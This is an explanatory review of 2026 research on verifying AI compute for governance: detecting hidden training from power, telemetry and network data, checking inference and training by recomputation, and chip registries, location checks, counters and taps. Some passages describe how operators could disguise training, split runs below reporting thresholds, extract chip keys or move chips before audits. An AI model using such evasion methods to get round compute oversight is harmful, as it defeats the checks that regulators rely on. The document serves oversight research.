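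Three studies tried to detect training automatically. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one GPU. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for an entire data centre.

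| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine NVIDIA models, up to eight GPUs at a time | Simulated data centre |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | 20; 2 would be enough |
| Categories | Training, inference, non-AI work | Training or not | Large training run or inference |
| Main result | 97% correct | 98.2% correct | At least 96% of training found, with 1% false alarms |
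| Hardest disguised training | 48–88% found; at least 98% with an extra rule | 43–87% found | 27% found in five minutes, 87% in a day |
| What the overseer needs | Physical access to the chip | Readings the operator can't falsify | A secure meter on the power supply |

The first two results come from real chips, and the methods worked well on unfamiliar cases. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on AI models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari left each type of GPU out of training in turn, and the classifier still recognised at least 99.4 percent of ordinary work on the missing type. But the researchers ran all the jobs themselves, on no more than eight GPUs at once. Neither study tested a working data centre or an operator with a real reason to cheat.

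High accuracy can also be misleading if training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. If an overseer used it to check 1,000 jobs and 10 of them were training, the overseer would probably find all 10 but also wrongly flag about 30 others.

The simulated meter is the most relevant to monitoring from outside, because it doesn't require access to the chips. The difficulty is that the rhythm of training drifts as machines heat up or slow down. Simple tests look for a rhythm at one fixed frequency, and the better of the two that Kimpson and colleagues tried fell from 98 to 59 percent detection with even a small drift. They therefore used a method from sonar that follows a changing signal. The software divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for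 the path through the frames with the highest score:

*V* = (sum of *L* − sum of jumps) / number of frames

Here *L* is the logarithm of how far the chosen frequency stands out in a frame, and a jump is the number of frequency steps between one frame and the next. A slowly drifting rhythm scores high because it stands out in every frame and needs few jumps. Inference produces random peaks that don't stay near the same frequency from frame to frame. One inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

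With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five minutes, an honest site would still set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results of many five-minute periods and raised an alarm only when enough evidence had built up. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method produced three false alarms.

These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to design the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real power data. Inference can also have a regular rhythm, for example when a group of machines runs only prefill. The meter would detect this rhythm without showing what caused it.

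In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, though they measured this on a very small model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had assumed that a slowdown of 20 percent might be enough to disguise training, and gave power draw a medium rating. The newer tests suggest that this was somewhat pessimistic, but a government that badly wanted a model might well accept using twice the computation.

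It gives a high rating to a variant in which an inspector reads the operator's code once, confirms that the chips are running approved work, and records their power and network use. Afterwards the inspector only has to check that the measurements still match, and asks to see the code again if they change. This avoids having to recognise every possible kind of training, but the operator has to let someone read very sensitive code.

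Power use at each site keeps its rhythm even when the sites synchronise infrequently. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, the chips in each learner still work in step, so a meter at each site could detect training. But the learners don't wait for one another, so their rhythms need not match. Two meters would show two training runs, but not that both were producing the same model. Ordinary synchronous training should make power use at all sites rise and fall together, which might allow an overseer to connect them, but none of the three studies tested this.

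Long training steps are another difficulty. Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms with one step every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Epoch AI's 23-site design would take about 5 seconds per step, and INTELLECT-1 took about 23 seconds. An overseer could search for slower rhythms but would need longer frames. The signal is also much weaker in a small installation, because the large swings come from many chips pausing together. On a single A100 drawing 370 watts, the rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts.

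Mixing different kinds of work smooths a site's total power draw, according to *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026), which used a model based partly on real job records. This smoothing does not necessarily hide training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the software detected training even when it made up only a fifth of the AI load.

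### Network traffic

A data centre operator can learn a lot from its network without reading any of the data. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Huawei's cloud business that reconstructs training jobs from network switch records. These records show which chips communicated, when, and how much data they sent.

The software first puts any two chips that communicate into the same group. Traffic that stays within a machine never reaches a switch, so the software also merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. Each resulting group is one job. The software then uses the sizes of transfers to work out how the customer has divided the model. Pipeline transfers between two chips are always the same size, while gradient exchanges consist of pieces of different sizes.

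Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of records was enough to correctly identify every job and its form of parallelism. Their system has been in regular use since October 2024, which makes this stronger evidence than a laboratory test. But its purpose is to find faults on a training platform, so it didn't have to distinguish training from inference. The platform's owner also runs the monitoring system, and customers had no reason to mislead it.

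Someone outside the data centre sees only encrypted traffic going in and out, but can still learn a lot from it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tested whether an observer could tell what groups of AI agents were doing from the size and timing of their encrypted messages to a cloud service. Its classifier identified the task about 85 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. However, it recognised what users were doing with a model and was not designed to detect training.

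Training across several sites makes traffic much harder to interpret. INTELLECT-1's servers trained independently for 38 minutes between exchanges, so most one-minute records would show no connection between them. Google's method sends data at every step, but the amount can be smaller than the cache traffic of a modest chat service.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the bandwidth between groups of chips highly as a way to distinguish training from inference, because training has to move gradients between the groups while inference only has to move text. It also warns that progress in distributed training could make the method ineffective. That has partly happened, and an inference service that sends caches between sites moves far more data than text alone would require.

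### Records that cloud companies hold

Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they charge for that use. Many also monitor network traffic and energy use to keep their equipment running. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests using such records to classify customers' work. It cites the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains technical records of more than 3,000 AI jobs. Classifiers trained on this data could distinguish ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy.

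That result is encouraging, but an overseer mainly needs to know whether a job is training or inference, and the type of model doesn't show that. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, add that the available datasets don't represent the training of the most advanced models.

Their paper is about compute structuring, which means dividing one large computation so that each part stays below a reporting limit. The term comes from finance, where people sometimes split a large payment to avoid a report to the authorities. A developer could run the parts one after another or at the same time, and could use several cloud companies.

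Seferis and Fist propose a two-stage check. In the first stage, each cloud company compares a job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above any one counts as possible training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold so that the check still catches the parts of a divided run. They suggest 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110.

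The second stage adds up a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

If three different cloud companies owned the three sites, each with 40,000 H100s, each part of the run would stay below California's threshold but far exceed the limit of 10^24 operations. The job durations, the traffic between the sites and the customer's identity would connect the three parts. To combine these records, the companies would have to report large jobs to one another or to a central body, with a consistent identifier for each customer. Seferis and Fist think anonymous identifiers could protect privacy. They expect the hardest part to be political, since the companies may be in countries that don't cooperate.

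*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* seems to contradict this, because it gives a low rating to counting the accelerators in a job. A state that controls all the data centres can present one large job as many small ones, and no independent company keeps records of who ordered them. Seferis and Fist assume that cloud companies are honest and only the customer is dishonest. Their conclusion is reasonable under that assumption, but it offers little help against a government or a company that owns its chips.

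Seferis and Fist argue for their proposal but did not test it on real records. False alarms are a likely problem. They want a speed limit low enough that training an advanced model would take at least three years. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, that limit is the peak speed of about 1,100 H100s, so any customer renting more than that would face inspection, whatever the chips were doing. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect few companies to work at this scale.

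The check on traffic between jobs is also weaker than it first appears. Seferis and Fist argue that training parts of an advanced model in parallel would require a very large exchange of data, even with 1,000 times less communication than usual. They relied on experiments with models of up to a billion parameters. Training for Covenant-72B has since cut communication by a factor of more than 4,000, compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step. Each participant uploaded about 13 megabits per second on average and downloaded roughly 16 times as much. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need about 28 times these rates, which may still not stand out among the traffic of a large cloud customer. Seferis and Fist also consider exchanges at regular intervals a recognisable sign. Covenant-72B's training had such exchanges, but Google's method replaces them with a steady flow. Seferis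 and Fist concede that their check would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

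## Tests of verifying work by recomputation

Recomputation directly tests an operator's account of what it computed. The operator records the inputs, outputs and settings of each piece of work, and a verifier reruns a random sample to see whether the results match. Power meters and traffic records can suggest that a site is training a model, but they can't confirm the operator's account.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them. If every check is perfect, the chance of finding at least one false record is

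1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 300 checks and 1 percent of the records false, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 checks would reveal a falsification rate of 0.1 percent with a probability of 96 percent. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 6,000 tokens per record, those checks take

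2 × 100 × 10^9 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18

operations, which one H100 at half its peak speed could perform in about two hours. The 3,200 records come from 50 batches of 64, so treating them as independent is optimistic, but even a much larger sample would be cheap.

The calculation covers only work that the operator recorded, so the verifier also needs evidence that the records are complete. Network taps that collect the samples might provide this evidence. The operator must also hand over the records before learning which ones the verifier will choose to check.

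The checks also have to be reliable. If each check had only a 50 percent chance of recognising a false record, the chance of detection in the first example would fall from 95 to 78 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance of rejecting a correct record, 300 checks would produce about three false accusations. Rounding is the main obstacle to perfect checks.

### Why honest reruns differ

In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, a chip can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. A chip that is working correctly therefore calculates (2,048 + 1) + 1 as 2,048, because it rounds 2,049 down both times, but calculates 2,048 + (1 + 1) as 2,050.

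Multiplying matrices involves adding up thousands of products, and the order depends on how the work is divided. With tensor parallelism, one chip might hold the 2048 and another the two 1s. The second chip would add its numbers first, and the total would be 2050. Batch size matters because software that processes more requests together chooses different kernels, the programs that perform individual operations on a chip. The type of chip matters because the order of some additions is built into the circuits.

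Chips usually keep running totals at higher precision than 16 bits, so real differences are much smaller than in this example. They can still change an answer when two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case on an H100. At the 280th token, a score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead and changed the rest of the text.

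In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only a server's load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. Pipeline parallelism causes less trouble for recomputation because it passes results between chips without splitting any sums. Cankaya got identical results running a model this way on one, two and four A100s.

### Allowing for small differences

One solution is to accept small discrepancies and look for large ones. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a test that compares the operator's text with what the verifier's own copy of the model would have produced.

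Models usually choose tokens partly at random. In a common method, the software gives each possible token *i* the score

*z*ᵢ = *l*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

and picks the highest. Here *l*ᵢ is the model's own score for the token, *g*ᵢ is random noise, and *T* (the temperature) controls how much the noise counts. A verifier who knows the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, can recreate the noise exactly. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one prefill pass and calculates, for each position,

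difference = highest *z* − *z* of the operator's token.

The difference is zero if both chose the same token. If the verifier gets 10.2 for its own choice and 10.1 for the operator's, rounding could easily explain the mismatch. A difference of 5 would be hard to explain that way. Since most tokens match even when something is wrong, the test averages the differences over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested verification by recomputation on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens per model in each of nine setups. The honest setups used A100s or H200s, singly or in groups of four, and two kinds of serving software. The faulty ones had a model compressed to four bits per parameter, a KV cache compressed to eight bits, the wrong temperature or the wrong seed. More than 98 percent of an honest operator's tokens matched the verifier's. The test distinguished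 the four-bit model from honest setups almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting the compressed cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000.

The test worked less well when it had to accept several kinds of hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 unless the verifier used the same setup as the operator. One honest setup differed from the others about as much as the compressed cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left that setup out of the main comparison for that model. Separating rounding differences from real changes therefore takes some judgement.

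In a more sensitive version, the operator stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activations. In tests, this version recognised the four-bit model from just two tokens. It needs no shared seed, but it can't show that the operator chose the tokens properly. Neither version has been tested with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

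### Making the software repeatable

A second approach is to make honest results match exactly. Batch-invariant kernels always add a request's numbers in the same order, whatever else the chip is processing, so the verifier doesn't need to know about the other requests. Early versions of these kernels were slow. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20 percent for a set from 2025. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a loss of 56 percent when only one of eleven requests on a machine needed a repeatable answer, because the software moved all eleven to the slower kernels.

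Xin and colleagues compared the standard and repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, two widely used serving programs, on four H100s. The repeatable mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the results vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. The researchers' system, Detent, avoids most of the slowdown by fixing the few values that determine the choice of kernel. In tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard software when tuned for the load.

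Qi and colleagues instead keep the batch shape fixed, padding shorter prompts so that a protected request always occupies the same place in a block of the same size. This added less than 1 percent to the response time of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, but the guarantee holds for only one batch size. *CoRun* (2026) also relies on fixed shapes. It distinguishes kernels that give the same result for any batch from those that do so only while the batch size stays the same. The second kind can be faster.

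Software that gives repeatable results on one type of chip can still give different results on another. Eigen Labs sells an inference service that customers can check by recomputation. *EigenAI*, its paper on the system (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), reports that 10,000 runs on two H100 machines all gave identical results, but that no results matched between an A100 and an H100. The company's kernels reached 95 to 98 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. If these figures hold up in large services, speed is no longer a strong argument against exact checks, but the verifier still needs the same type of chip as the operator.

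### Reproducing a chip's rounding

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to recompute work without the same chip by imitating the chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The team gave NVIDIA's matrix circuits carefully chosen inputs to work out how they add numbers. Some inputs contained large numbers that cancelled out and a tiny one that remained in the sum only if the circuit added in a certain order.

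They found that an A100 adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the next eight, while an H100 adds all sixteen at once. Suppose the first two products are 65,504 and −65,504, the last two are 0.0005 each, and everything else is zero. By their reconstruction, the A100 cancels the large numbers first and ends with 0.001. The H100 lines up all sixteen with the largest, cuts off the digits that don't fit, and ends with 0.

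Hawkeye matched every bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, in tests covering three generations of NVIDIA chips and several number formats. But it is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor for a 4,096-by-4,096 multiplication that an H100 at half its peak speed would finish in about 0.3 milliseconds. Badash and colleagues left attention and whole models for future work.

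In the first part of a study, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches risks from advanced AI, repeated inference on real chips with unmodified software. The results were identical down to the last bit when the chip type, model weights (parameters), software versions, parallel layout and batch size stayed the same. The layout has to be recorded separately for prefill and decode. If the software mixes the two phases in one batch, the record must also include the phase and length of each request.

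The number of other requests affected the results, but their content did not. Results matched between different cards of the same type, and between H100s and H200s, which have similar arithmetic circuits. The exceptions came from kernels used for some heavily compressed models. These kernels let parallel calculations add to a total in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya then built an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the GPU results. In tests on parts of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, it exactly matched calculations on A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips when they used an open NVIDIA library. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model on an A100. For NVIDIA's proprietary library, which PyTorch normally uses, Cankaya first had to catalogue which kernel the library uses for each matrix size. Even with the catalogue, the emulator failed in one H100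 test with 100 tokens of text, where 38 percent of the values from one multiplication differed. It matched at 250 tokens and above.

Cankaya concludes that modern inference is repeatable unless a kernel adds numbers in random order. However, Qi and colleagues found that on an H100 handling one request at a time, the default attention software produced two different answers in four runs of the same prompt. Switching to other attention software solved the problem. A verifier should therefore test whether a setup repeats its results before relying on exact matches, because recording the software version is not always enough.

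The four approaches make quite different demands:

| Approach | What the verifier must know, besides text and weights | Chips the verifier can use | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Sampling method and seed | Several types, after measuring normal differences | Whole models, up to 30 billion parameters |
| Xin and colleagues | Software, fixed kernel settings, layout and seed | Same type as the operator | Whole models, up to 70 billion parameters |
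| Badash and colleagues | Chip type and the software's order of operations | Any processor | Single matrix multiplications |
| Cankaya | Chip type, software, layout and batch sizes | Same type, or any processor with the emulator | Whole models on real chips; four billion parameters in emulation |

All four need the model's weights to check a real service, and companies guard these closely. Exact methods can also confirm more of the operator's account. Cankaya replayed work on a different type of chip and measured how far the results differed. A change of attention software was clearly detectable, but a change of batch size could not be distinguished from the differences between chips. Batch size matters to an overseer because it shows how much work the machine was doing at once.

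Emulation would help most in disputes, or when a verifier can't get the operator's type of chip. Going by Cankaya's figures, about 30 server processors could emulate the 3,200 checks in a day, assuming a tenfold slowdown. At Hawkeye's measured speed, the same work would take about 15,000 M4 Pro processors. Badash and colleagues didn't optimise Hawkeye for speed, but the gap shows how uncertain the number of processors needed still is.

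### Cached prefixes

If a service reuses a cached prefix, the verifier may need to know how an earlier request produced it, because with ordinary software the stored numbers can depend on how the service computed them. Xin and colleagues give the example of a service that processes 100 tokens in prefill and then generates 50 in decode. It groups the additions differently from a service that processes all 150 in prefill. This happens in every long chat, because the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that a model gives the same answer with a cached prefix as without one, provided that the kernels are deterministic and the software always picks the most likely token. That argument assumes that the stored numbers are the same however the service computed them.

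For an exact check, the verifier has to know where the cached text ends and which earlier requests produced it. For each stretch of cached text, the record must show whether it came from prefill or decode and give the batch size, software and layout used. If another machine built the cache, the verifier also needs that machine's chip type and evidence that the cache arrived unchanged. A hash, a short code calculated from the data, could provide this evidence. If the service compressed the cache, the record must include the compression format.

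Caching also makes checking a request take more computation than serving it. For a typical request in the coding sessions that Wu and colleagues studied, a verifier without the cache would have to process 77 times as many prompt tokens as the service did. Loading a saved copy of the cache would avoid this, but the verifier would still have to check that the copy was correct. Checking whole sessions would be more efficient, since the verifier could build the cache once and use it for every turn.

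Karvonen and colleagues' method does not need this history, because it treats the differences as rounding error. Detent does not need it either. Its runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 70B produced the same bits when the batch and the split between cached and new text changed. This is the most direct test of cached work, but it used one fixed setup on four GPUs. None of these experiments ran prefill on one type of chip and decode on another, or sent a cache between sites.

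### Records of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would take far too much computation, and two runs done honestly from different random starting points produce different models. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that short stretches of training are easier to check. If the operator has committed to a starting state and the order of the data, a verifier can repeat a few steps and expect the same result apart from rounding differences.

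The company Gensyn removed the rounding differences as well. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s in six machines for about four weeks. The software fixed the order of additions within each chip, the order of the training text and the order in which machines combined their gradients. A single NVIDIA GPU, Apple chip or ordinary processor can therefore repeat the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and get exactly the same update.

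At the speeds Gensyn reports, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step, and the run had about 85,000 steps. Gensyn published a hash for every step but saved the model only every 100 steps, so a verifier may have to repeat many earlier steps to reach a particular one. The company plans for many volunteers to check different steps.

The main drawback is that training was about five times slower than with ordinary PyTorch on the same six machines, not counting six seconds per step for the hashes. Much of the slowdown comes from making very different chips produce matching results, which a verifier with the operator's type of chip wouldn't need. The fixed order also slowed communication. In a separate test with six machines, combining one block of gradients took 2.8 seconds instead of 0.8. The run is strong evidence that exact checks of training are possible. But it needed only about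 4 × 10^21 operations, less than a two-thousandth of the EU threshold, so it is weak evidence of how much such checks would slow training of the largest models.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a method that takes less computation but relies more on trust. A recording program runs alongside the training software. At every step it stores a hash of the data and fingerprints of the model before and after the update, and it repeats about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random. If *k* steps are false, the chance that these repeats catch at least one is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is about 10 percent for ten false steps and 95 percent for 300. The fingerprints add protection by linking each step to the next.

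In tests on two GPUs with models of up to two billion parameters, recording and checking increased training time by at most 19 percent. The system almost always detected unauthorised changes to the training data that were large enough to affect a model's behaviour. But the recorder runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, which is their first use for the system. A treaty between rival governments would need much stronger protection for the recorder.

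Other proposals allow small differences in training too. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and allows for normal variation, because results are hard to repeat exactly in software optimised for speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputes selected blocks of fine-tuning or inference inside protected hardware, and combines hashes of the records with a numerical tolerance.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to check than ordinary training, because most of the work can consist of generating answers, as it did in INTELLECT-2. Xin and colleagues repeated the answer generation exactly with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their training software also reproduced the probabilities of the chosen tokens bit for bit. A full training step took up to 18 percent longer than with standard software. They ran these tests on one installation, not with answers from many contributors.

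### Logs for asynchronous training

When sites train asynchronously, the order of events can change the result by much more than rounding does. Suppose a central synchroniser moves a shared parameter halfway towards each report it receives, starting from 0. If one site reports 4 and then another reports 8, the parameter moves to 2 and then to 5. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, it moves to 4 and stays there. Real systems use more complicated rules, but a verifier still faces the problem that the result depends on the order of the reports.

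For a system like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, the log would have to list every merge, with the fragment of the model involved, the learners that contributed, and how much text each had processed since its last report. It would also have to record the version of the model each learner started from, the exact step at which it received the merged result, and each time a learner left or came back. If the sites use compression with error feedback, the saved state must include the information that each site held back for the next message.

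An outside verifier could use a log like the one Google's system can keep to repeat a run in pieces, rerunning one learner between two merges and checking the merges separately. The verifier could rerun that learner from its starting state, data and incoming updates, without needing machines at every site. Repeating the merges would take little computation because they mostly involve averaging. If the sender and receiver both recorded a hash of each update, the verifier could check whether the logs from different sites described the same run.

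This is still a design. Gensyn's machines exchanged gradients at every step within a single cluster, and Liu and Sharma used two GPUs, so neither experiment shows how well an outsider could verify a model trained at several distant sites.

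## Proposed oversight measures and the dispute over them

Recomputation can confirm the work that sites declare, but it can't reveal an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists four things an overseer has to establish: that operators did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody is hiding a data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Dispersed computing makes the last of these much harder to establish.

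The proposed measures differ widely in how close they are to working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 of them in April 2026. "Deployable" means that working systems exist, and "near-term" means that a measure needs engineering but no basic research. Measures that need research look plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones are only concepts.

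| Measure | What an overseer would get from it | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Location proof by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software |
| Fast links only within an approved group | A limit on how many chips can work closely together | Speculative |
| Network taps in tamper-proof enclosures | What data the chips exchange | Needs research |
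| Operation counters inside chips | How much arithmetic each chip has done | Needs research |
| Customer identification | Who rents chips | Near-term |
| Inspections | What is in a building on the day of the visit | Deployable |

The measures that would do most for a treaty between rivals are mostly the least ready. Inspections are the main exception.

### Keeping track of chips

A chip registry would give every advanced AI chip a unique identity and record each change of owner until the chip is destroyed. Starting the record at the factory is practical because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips of the more advanced generations in 2023.

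A registry helps with dispersed computing because it counts all of an owner's chips, wherever they are. The company with 40,000 H100s at each of three sites would appear as the owner of 120,000, even if none of the sites looked remarkable from above. The registry would not show who rents the chips, and it would start out incomplete. Epoch AI couldn't trace about five million existing AI chips to a company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, suggests finding such chips through sales records, intelligence agencies, power monitoring, surprise inspections and informants. Sastry and colleagues warn that an oppressive government could misuse a registry.

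A registry also goes out of date when someone smuggles a chip abroad. Location checks could detect this. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away by fibre, or 600 kilometres by a radio link at the full speed of light. It can't be in Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

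GPS would be more precise than signal delay, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds signal delay precise enough for export controls. It estimates that a software version with several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, roughly the price of 32 H100s. It also recommends combining the checks with a registry, since a chip's location is of little use without a record of where the chip should be.

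The secret key is the weak point, because someone with physical access to a chip might extract it and have another machine answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method correctly identified up to 100 percent of chips, though only in small tests. Companies already use timing to check which country holds their data, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, and they also have difficulty knowing whether to trust the reply.

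Location checks help fairly little in overseeing dispersed training. They can confirm that chips are at their declared sites, but not who is using them or for what, so a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia would pass every check.

### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are nonetheless the hardware measure closest to becoming law, because American politicians want to stop smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* says that large-scale smuggling undermines the export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

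The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The new controls were not yet law, but the article cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists location checks by signal as one option, along with on-site audits and certification by an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips. The Act therefore might not lead to signal checks. In the version the House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have a year to impose it, rather than the 180 days in the original bill.

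Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors came. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is good, and nuclear inspectors have long relied on short-notice inspections for the same reason.

The industry has reportedly given conflicting answers about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing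 in writing and didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account is consistent with IAPS's findings. The doubts seem more justified about protecting the key than about measuring the delay.

### Limits and counters inside the chip

Chip designers could also build in a limit so that a chip exchanges data at full speed only within an approved group. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would hold traffic to chips outside the group below one gigabyte per second. An NVIDIA Rubin GPU can send data to other racks at 200 times that rate. The limit would make ordinary training across many groups very slow.

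No such chips existed in April 2026, and the case for building them has weakened. A limit of one gigabyte per second would allow more traffic than Google's links carried when it trained a model across four regions, but a lower limit would interfere with ordinary services. At one gigabyte per second each, eight chips could send Llama 3.1 70B's 10.7-gigabyte cache for a long prompt to another group in 1.3 seconds. At a tenth of that rate, the transfer would take 13 seconds, longer than most users would wait. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has worked out a limit that would prevent the most advanced training and still permit legitimate large-scale computing.

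A counter inside each chip would suit dispersed training better, because the count stays with the chip wherever it goes. H100s already count their operations, but engineers designed these counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. One proposed design would put 10,000 small security blocks on every chip, each with an allowance that runs down with use. When a block's allowance reached zero, the block would shut off its part of the chip until a regulator renewed the allowance. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of those on an H100. An overseer would still have to work out which chips had contributed to which model.

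These counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If development began in April 2026, they would be in wide enough use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Even at the slower of two projected growth rates, decentralised training runs would pass California's threshold in 2029.

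### Taps on the network

Network taps would record the data that chips send one another, including the programs they load. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines how governments that don't trust each other could use them. Both sides would inspect the taps before installation, and the operator would declare which models, data and code its chips run. Analysts would then check the recorded traffic for anything that doesn't fit the declaration. They would work on a small trusted cluster that both governments can physically secure, so that neither learns the other's secrets.

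A tap on a cluster's network would see too much data to store in full. A single 400-gigabit link at full load carries 4.3 petabytes a day, and a large site has tens of thousands of such links. A practical tap would have to keep hashes and random samples, which the trusted cluster could check by recomputation. Recording only what enters and leaves a cluster, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, takes far less storage.

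Taps at the edge of each site could also show which sites work together, which satellites and power meters do not do well. If one site's tap records an outgoing update and another site's tap records the same data coming in, the two sites probably took part in the same training run. Data arriving from a place without a tap would point to an undeclared site. The taps would miss hidden sites that communicated only with one another, a problem that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* leaves out of its scope.

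Some versions could work with existing chips, while the strongest would need new hardware next to the chip. The hardest unsolved problem is proving from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. Operators would also have to accept devices from a rival government on their most sensitive machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges the risk of doing so and recommends vetting the devices extensively and restricting what they can do.

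### Customers, inspectors and informants

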